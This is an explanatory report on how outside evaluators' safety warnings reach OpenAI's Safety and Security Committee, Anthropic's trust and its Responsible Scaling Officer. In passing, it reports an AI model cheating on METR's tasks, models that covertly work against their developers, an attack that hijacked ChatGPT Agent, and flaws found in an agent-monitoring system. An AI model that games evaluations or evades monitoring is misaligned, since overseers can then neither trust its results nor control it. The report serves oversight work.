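# Boards, trusts and safety committees at AI developers as recipients of outside evaluators' warnings

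## What does an outside evaluator do, and to whom at the company can a warning go?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their most capable AI models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into a computer network or evading human supervision. They also bring in outside evaluators, who are people or organisations not employed by the developer, to test models or review safety claims. Some developers have also set up bodies beside or above management to oversee safety. OpenAI has a committee of its nonprofit's board, Anthropic has a trust that elects directors, and Google DeepMind has councils of senior staff. An evaluator's finding reaches one of these bodies only if a rule requires someone to pass it on or someone chooses to do so.

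The difficulty is greatest just before a launch. Suppose a small non-profit evaluator has a week to test an unreleased model and concludes, three days before the launch date, that the model is unsafe. It has signed a confidentiality agreement, so it cannot go to the press. Its only contacts at the company are on the team that hired it. That team may agree with the finding, dispute it or promise to look at it after launch, and the evaluator may never learn whether anyone more senior heard about it. Taking the warning past that team to someone with more authority is called escalation. The terms on which evaluators work make such a case plausible.

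### Who the evaluators are

Some outside evaluators are individuals, such as red-teamers, who attack a model with hostile or awkward requests to find where its safeguards fail. OpenAI worked with more than 100 red-teamers from 29 countries before it launched GPT-4o in 2024, and gave them access to successive versions of the model over several months, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI also recruits subject experts. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a panel of these experts tried their own biological scenarios on a version of GPT-5 that answers any request, harmful or not, and then scored how much the model had helped. The experts give their input through surveys, where they could also raise any concerns.

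Most evaluators that publish under their own names are organisations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, is best known for measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, builds public tools for understanding AI systems, and SecureBio, also a non-profit, tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology. Others are commercial firms, such as Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which tests models' hacking ability. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked OpenAI who had tested its o3 model, the company named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes.

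Those two institutes are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test models under voluntary agreements, and their staff deal with the company and also answer to a government. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, producing an attack that worked about half the time.

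### The usual terms of work

An evaluator typically gets access to the model, a deadline, a confidentiality agreement and a contact at the company. OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access for its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR had remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" variant with the safeguards removed. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it answers, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims.

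METR could not produce a firm estimate of the model's abilities. The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Counting the cheating as failure, METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR called none of its figures robust. It still judged, based partly on test scores OpenAI had shared, that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to capabilities. A warning from an evaluator in this position would probably come with wide margins of error and a request for more time, and a team with a launch date can set it aside without acting in bad faith.

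Outside evaluators usually have little time. A voluntary code of practice under the EU's AI Act treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the newer GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

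OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with assessors, including confidentiality terms. One excerpt requires the assessor to submit its work for written approval "prior to any publication or disclosure", and the definition of confidential information includes the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Another exempts research results obtained from the publicly available version of a model and ends the duty of secrecy after two years for anything that is not a trade secret. The restriction is therefore strictest before launch, when a warning could still affect the company's decision.

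It is less clear how much these clauses matter in practice. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its GPT-5.6 Sol post only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and that nobody should treat the exercise as formal oversight. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* similarly says there was no formal expectation that METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude would inform deployment decisions. Evaluators also keep secrets from their own colleagues. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only the METR researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and that they refer to it by an animal codename, so a tester with a concern may have only a few people to talk to.

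The public version of a finding can also be much less detailed than the private one. In the summer of 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, reviewed the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In such cases, the effect of the full report depends on who inside the company reads it.

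The developer has the stronger position in negotiating all this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers with substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Money matters less than one might expect. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, never makes payment depend on the result, and says that some decline it. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator that takes a warning to someone above its contact at the company risks not being invited back.

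### The ladder inside a developer

The lowest-level recipient of a warning is the team that hires the evaluator. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, developers' internal teams generally run the risk assessment, and outsiders complement their work. Above that team there is usually an internal safety group or officer. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, which recommends safeguards to management. At Anthropic it is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves deployments together with the chief executive. Next come the chief executive and then the board or one of its committees. Anthropic has a further layer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors.

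| Body | Developer | Type | Founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI | Committee of the nonprofit's board | May 2024 |
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI | Internal staff group | December 2023 |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic | Trust that elects directors | 2023 |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Single staff post | 2023 |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Google DeepMind | Internal council of senior staff | By 2023 |
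| AGI Safety Council | Google DeepMind | Internal council of senior staff | By 2025 |

An outside evaluator's findings can reach a company's board or trust without the evaluator having any say in how. Anthropic's 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten, is an example. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had decided to deploy a model, they would share that decision with the board and the trust before going ahead, along with the internal assessment and "any external feedback". On paper, then, the outside view did reach the board and the trust, but only after management had made its decision, and in a package that management had put together.

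Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems or staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a developer can handle their concerns. It can have no formal procedure, or it can send concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, to an independent body such as the board, or to a government. The paper recommends naming the senior employee and passing serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trust.

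### What a board is for

A board of directors appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, approves the company's largest decisions and oversees the rest, but does not run the company from day to day. Delaware law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and must not ignore the warnings it produces.

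The case closest to an outside evaluator's problem is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which a stockholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. According to the complaint, positive listeria tests, some of them from an outside laboratory, had reached management, but the board had no system for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed. An AI developer whose board had no way of hearing about dangerous models would look similar. However, directors win most suits of this kind, and a developer with a safety committee has already done more than Blue Bell had.

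Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. In Delaware, directors of such a company must balance that purpose against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This gives directors legal cover to delay a profitable product on safety grounds, but an evaluator can't enforce the duty, because only stockholders above a minimum stake can sue over how the directors struck the balance. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation.

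### Why an evaluator might want to reach that high

For many findings, the technical team is the right recipient. If engineers can fix a flaw, telling them directly is quickest. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its live safeguards, though the two had not verified the fixes. Technical teams can also act on advice about methods. When OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst-case dangers of its open-weight model gpt-oss, it changed its procedure in response to some suggestions and explained why it rejected others.

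Reporting a finding becomes difficult when it implies that the launch should wait. The testing team usually cannot order a delay, and the executives who could order one have promised the product to customers and investors. A board committee with the power to halt a release could act on the finding, and its members have less at stake in the launch date. But directors are part-time, few can judge a disputed test result without help, and most of what they know about a model comes from the managers whose decision the evaluator is questioning. If the committee starts by asking management for its view, the evaluator may have gained little beyond a record of the warning.

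How much a body above management is worth to an evaluator comes down to four questions, which can be put to each body in the table:

1. What can it decide? Some bodies can stop a release, while others only advise the people who can.
2. Who informs it? If management writes every briefing, an outside finding arrives in management's words, or does not arrive.
3. Can an outsider reach it directly, without management choosing whether or how to pass the finding on? A published address or a clause in the evaluator's contract would count. Knowing a director socially would not.
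4. Has it acted on something that an outsider found? This is the hardest to answer from public documents, since a committee that quietly delayed a model and a committee that never met about it can leave the same public record.

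## What can OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee decide, and who informs it?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the release of a model, so an outside evaluator who judges a model unsafe has good reason to warn it. The committee got its firmest powers in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed the terms of its restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its sources of information are weaker, because under OpenAI's published policies outside findings go to a staff group that advises management, and the committee oversees management's decisions.

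### From advisers to overseers

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024, after Nathan Labenz, a red-teamer, had taken his concerns about GPT-4 to a member of the earlier board. OpenAI (2024) listed its first members as four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior staff, including the head of preparedness, whose team assessed models for catastrophic risks. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and it had 90 days to make its first ones. An outside warning to the committee would have reached the chief executive and some of the managers responsible for the tests. OpenAI also promised to consult outside experts, including Rob Joyce and John Carlin, as advisers to the committee.

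By September 2024, OpenAI no longer listed Altman or any staff as members of the Safety and Security Committee. The board had accepted the committee's recommendation that it become an independent board committee. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other listed members were the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman and a retired general, Paul Nakasone. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would have authority to delay a release while safety concerns remained. It was to exercise this authority "along with the full board", so it's unclear whether the committee could have delayed a model by itself.

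The restructuring of October 2025 split OpenAI's governance between two boards. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, which became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The committee stayed with the Foundation but oversees safety and security at both organizations. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. All the other Foundation directors at the time sat on both boards.

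### What the committee can decide

The attorneys general allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions from OpenAI, which are set out in a memorandum of understanding with California and a parallel statement from Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed much of the restructuring, reviews each concession and quotes the passages on the committee. The committee oversees and reviews the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can also require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release.

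Under a separate clause of the company's charter, the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security questions, not the stockholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This is stricter than the usual duty in a Delaware public benefit corporation, which is to balance stockholders' interests with others. A director who voted to ignore a serious warning because a delay would cost money would breach the charter.

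These are strong powers, but the right of approval rests on a contract that OpenAI has not published. The contract could require the company to get the committee's agreement before each major release, in which case the committee could ask to see an evaluator's report before agreeing. It could instead let the company go ahead unless the committee objects, and then someone would first have to tell the committee about a problem.

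Not For Private Gain also asks OpenAI to publish the written consent in which the nonprofit's board defined the committee's authority, and to explain what the company counts as a "safety and security" decision. It asks, for instance, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The scope of the committee's authority also matters during testing. The committee is overseeing OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which involved models that OpenAI was still testing and had not released. The committee could probably have intervened then, since the agreements cover the development of models as well as their deployment, but the text that would settle this is private.

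The committee has the power to delay, and Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays. If OpenAI ignored the committee, it would be up to the attorneys general to act. Leaders of both OpenAI entities must meet regularly with the attorneys general, who can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. An outside evaluator is not a party to the agreements, but it could write to either attorney general's office.

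California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The claims include public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. The case could bring out internal records of what the committee knew, as the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman brought out Kolter's testimony.

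### How an outside finding moves up

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the ordinary route to a release decision. It applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and to AI agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what such systems can do. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Models that reach High need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development. The decision then goes through five steps.

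1. OpenAI runs a set of automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, and staff put the results into a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or it can ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may include red-teaming by experts or tests by outside evaluators.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and what risk remains. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose different conditions.
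4. OpenAI's management approves or rejects the recommendation.
5. The SSC oversees management's decision.

An outside evaluator's work can enter at the second or third step. OpenAI commits to working with third parties to test a model's capabilities, but only if it judges that the release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Outside tests of safeguards have similar conditions. The SAG may also seek an independent expert opinion on the evidence before it, and that opinion becomes "one part of the holistic evidence" it reviews.

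A small non-profit might conclude, three days before launch, that a model is unsafe. If OpenAI commissioned the test, the staff who hired the evaluator can include the result in a report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). If the SAG finds the result convincing and recommends a delay, but management overrules it, the committee has a clear disagreement to look into. The case is more awkward if the SAG finds the result unconvincing, perhaps for good technical reasons, and recommends release. Management then has no reason to question the recommendation and approves it. The committee oversees a decision that everyone inside the company agreed on, and the evaluator's dissent may appear only as a paragraph in a long report.

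None of the framework's provisions on testing, internal governance or outside participation requires anyone to send an evaluator's report to the committee, edited or not. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, and they can raise suspected breaches under a company policy, but these provisions give outside evaluators neither right. OpenAI also directs the SAG to recommend further actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", provided they still reduce the risk. That instruction is sensible for ordinary engineering problems, but it works against an evaluator whose main request is for more time.

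The framework tells OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards for that level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. The campaign Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not updated the framework with standards for Critical models and had restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI listed protective measures for Astra, such as isolated testing environments and extra monitoring. The campaign regards these as improvised, though it credits OpenAI for slowing its training and promising new rules. The public account doesn't show whether the committee approved any of this.

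### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework commits OpenAI to very little on outside experts, from whom the company "may solicit and obtain input". That input can include tests by independent evaluators and opinions to help the SAG judge whether a release is safe.

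| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy on severe risks | Compliance with Californian and EU rules |
| Size of harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Models covered | Released models and major internal agents | Released models and, for some risks, internal ones |
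| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with" third parties, if it sees a need and testing is feasible | OpenAI "may" seek input |
| Who receives outside opinions | The SAG | The SAG |
| The SSC's part | Oversees decisions on safeguards | Receives material changes to the policy, for oversight |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer policy a watered-down version of the older one. It criticizes the policy for dropping the duty to stop development at the Critical level and for no longer making the SAG responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Both specific criticisms are fair. But the newer policy applies to much smaller disasters, and it covers large-scale manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework. The older promise on outside testing already had so many conditions that OpenAI could skip a test without breaking it, so evaluators lose less from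 the change of verb than it seems.

The two documents differ more in legal force. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework, while the Preparedness Framework is mainly a voluntary policy. An evaluator whom OpenAI never invited or consulted would therefore have no breach of the enforceable document to complain about. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework still governs. When it published the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) called the older policy "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

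The committee's role also differs between the two policies. In 2024 OpenAI promised to build a unified safety framework that the committee would approve. Under the newer policy, the company presents material changes to the committee "for oversight", a looser term than approval. It must also present them to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which oversees the policy for EU purposes, so an evaluator working under the EU code might have a reason to write to that board.

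OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the older policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no new version appears to have come out by mid-November. The existing text doesn't mention the split between the Foundation and the Group, or the committee's power under the 2025 agreements to require safeguards and stop releases. The rewrite would be the natural place to add a rule that evaluators' reports go to the committee. The latest public description of the process, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November 2026, keeps the same order, in which determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and the SSC oversees them.

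### Who briefs the committee

According to OpenAI's September 2024 announcement, company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee also receives regular reports on technical assessments and post-release monitoring, and it has regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams. In the announcement, OpenAI also said it wanted more independent testing by outside organisations, but it did not connect that testing to the committee.

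All of these sources are inside the company, though they may still be reliable, and contact with the safety teams lets the committee bypass executives if a researcher is willing to speak up. But an outside evaluator's view will usually reach the committee through a manager's summary, which can be accurate and still omit what a director would most want to know, such as that the evaluator had less time than promised or disagreed with the company's reading of a result.

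The committee can request more information before a final review, and Kolter testified that such requests had delayed some models. But directors can only ask for a report if they know it exists, and OpenAI's system cards, which name outside testers, tend to come out with the model, after the decision has been made.

The arrangement for safety incidents is no more direct. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from its own monitoring, staff, users, regulators or the press. Staff then investigate and escalate it under an internal response plan, but the passage describing this process does not name the committee among the recipients. Not For Private Gain asks whether OpenAI told the committee about the earlier failures of its test environments, which began at least two months before the Hugging Face attack.

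It is also somewhat unclear who now prepares the reports at the bottom of the chain. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI told the technology site TNW that it had not disbanded the team, according to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). It said research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

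According to both accounts, specialists in different areas now do the work. TNW notes that having analysts closer to the engineers who can fix problems may be an advantage. The committee is at a disadvantage if no single team sees all the findings, because a warning about cyber capabilities and a warning about weak monitoring may reach the SAG separately, even though they are alarming mainly in combination.

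### Overlapping boards and missing staff

A well-informed committee also needs time and some independence from the company, and Not For Private Gain doubts that this one has enough of either. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired people to make grants. The 2025 agreements oblige OpenAI Group to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, at no charge. The contract for this support is also unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee has asked for analysts and failed to get them or has never asked.

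Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave some support to this criticism in the Musk trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit could oversee safety well without doing its own safety research, but the committee needs someone who can read an evaluator's technical report and judge whether management's summary was fair. Kolter can do that, as perhaps can some of his colleagues, but he also has a university department to run.

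The overlap between the boards is a more basic problem. A director who sits on both must protect the mission at the Foundation and also answer for the company's success at the Group. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that the overlap keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together and avoids fragmented governance. This reasoning has some merit, since directors on both boards hear about the company's plans early. But the overlap also means that most of the people who could back the committee against management sit on the company's board. Directors on both boards must take yearly training in their separate duties.

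In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added two more directors to both boards, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY. Not For Private Gain notes that both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. The board to which the SSC belongs therefore now includes the heads of two OpenAI customers. Neither appointment notice put them on the SSC, and their companies' ties to OpenAI don't show that either would vote to release an unsafe model.

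OpenAI has given a reason for the overlap, defended its use of two frameworks, and conceded that the Preparedness Framework needs rewriting. None of these statements is about the committee's staff.

### Paul Christiano and the October deadlines

On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as a member of both the nonprofit's and the company's boards, but according to the Foundation's notice he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, like Kolter.

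In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, stressing that these were rough personal estimates. He said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he asked outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A committee member who believes this is likely to want outside evidence, although his statement does not mention evaluators or how they might reach him.

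Christiano, who sits on the committee, is also a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the US government's testing institute. According to the Foundation's notice, he will recuse himself in his CAISI role from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This protects the independence of the tests. It also means that CAISI testers with a troubling result should not be able to go through him to reach the committee, which could stop the launch. Their findings should reach it through the company, as anyone else's would.

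His appointment also bore on a promise to the attorneys general that by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, at least one director besides the committee's chair would serve only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site that grades the company's compliance, accepts that Christiano met the requirement about six weeks early but considers this the bare minimum. Of the Foundation's 11 directors, nine also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had originally said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the nonprofit's board, but a newcomer filled the role instead, so no director had to give up a seat on the company's board.

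OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and the first was due at about the same time. Not For Private Gain had asked the company to explain in it when the committee had halted or delayed a model, how the committee learned of safety incidents, and what staff and funds it had. The company does not appear to have published the report by mid-November 2026.

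## What can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and who informs them?

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together whether a model is safe enough to release. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is less directly involved in that decision than the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is at OpenAI. The trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, but the company needs its approval for a safety decision in only one situation. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to make Anthropic commission an outside review of the company's risk assessment, which OpenAI's published policies don't give the SSC the right to do.

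### How the trust gets its power

In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect and remove the directors, who often receive part of their pay in shares. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it argued that this pushes directors towards stockholders' financial interests, while AI might greatly help or harm people who have no contract with the company and no say in it. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation did not make its directors answerable to those people. The company wanted most of its directors to also answer to people with no financial stake in it.

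Anthropic gave the trust its power through a special class of stock, Class T, which only the trust holds. Class T stock has almost no financial value, but it lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. The number was to rise from one of five directors to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, and the company promised the trust a board majority within four years. The trust also gets advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly change the company or its business. This notice gives the trustees a chance to object but no right to block the action, and it's unclear whether releasing a risky model would require notice.

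Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it is a "purpose trust". Its purpose mirrors the company's, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Most trusts instead manage property for particular beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. An outside evaluator who thought the trustees had ignored a warning would have no obvious way to sue them.

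Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. The trustees now choose their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They serve one-year terms so that the other trustees regularly reconsider them.

Anthropic kept the trust when it went public in November 2026. Its prospectus divides the stock into five classes, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and thezvi's newsletter analysis of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

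| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other insiders | One per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On limited matters only |
| F | Founder LLC, a company for the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None on general matters |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

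The founders' 50.1% of the vote applies to electing the remaining directors, but not the directors the trust elects. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so public investors can't outvote the founders on general matters, however many shares they buy.

Because of the trust's power over the board, Nasdaq rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some requirements, including an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

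### The trustees and the directors they chose

The five original trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's SSC. Only Shah, the chair, remains. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank in Washington, joined in 2025. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined. Anthropic (2026) has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

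That makes four known trustees out of an intended five. None is an AI researcher, though Cuéllar co-led California's working group on frontier AI models. In thezvi's view, the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This matters to outside evaluators because a trustee who received a disputed test result would probably need someone to explain it. The trustees' agreement with Anthropic lets them ask for resources as well as information, so they could presumably ask the company to pay for a technical adviser.

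The trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, well within the four-year limit, when the trust added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the trust, quotes Anthropic's announcement that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board". Shah also credits the trust with appointing Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. The board has had at least six members in 2026, so a majority would take at least four, and the fourth trust appointee is probably Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House.

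Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, which Anthropic's October filing disclosed. It is Anthropic's closest equivalent to OpenAI's SSC, but its powers are much less clear. Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy doesn't mention the committee and assigns the relevant tasks to the whole board.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they choose may have one. A second article in Financial Express reports that Hastings holds 9,410 shares, that a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in the public offering, and that Liddell proposed to buy $3 million of stock. These are small sums for wealthy people, but Anthropic argued in 2023, as part of its case for the trust, that owning shares aligns directors with stockholders.

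### What the Responsible Scaling Officer decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) is a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, makes the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) responsible for carrying it out. Under the policy, the RSO approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against it, makes sure the work has enough resources, proposes changes to the policy, and interprets unclear passages. The RSO also receives reports of possible breaches through a channel open only to staff.

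On paper, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has a stronger position than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. Anthropic's policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive. If both must agree to a release, the RSO alone can stop it, and an outside evaluator with a serious finding would have good reason to want the RSO to see it.

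The policy describes the RSO as a member of staff, so the post is not independent of the company. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took it over in October 2024. If he still holds it, both people who must approve a release are founders who each kept nearly 240 million shares after the public offering. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, at which each holding was worth about $21 billion.

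Their formal decision comes with each Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. For each model, it presents the evidence on dangerous capabilities and behaviour, describes the safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The company "will usually" also ask trusted outside experts for comments. The draft then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the internal feedback and any outside feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development or deployment plans that depend on it can proceed. After approving the report, they "promptly" send the board and the trust their decision,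 the report and the internal feedback.

That last list omits outside feedback. The 2025 policy required management to pass it on before deployment, but version 3.4 does not require this at all. The omission may be accidental, and a Risk Report should still describe relevant tests by outsiders. But an outside expert's critical comments can now reach only the two people whose decision they criticise, unless a director or trustee asks for them.

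Timing is a bigger difficulty for an evaluator who finds a problem three days before a launch. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a model between reports, and that model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. Deployments still need the RSO's approval, but the rule about informing the board and the trust covers only Risk Reports. They might hear about the launch through the trust's regular briefings or ordinary board business, possibly late.

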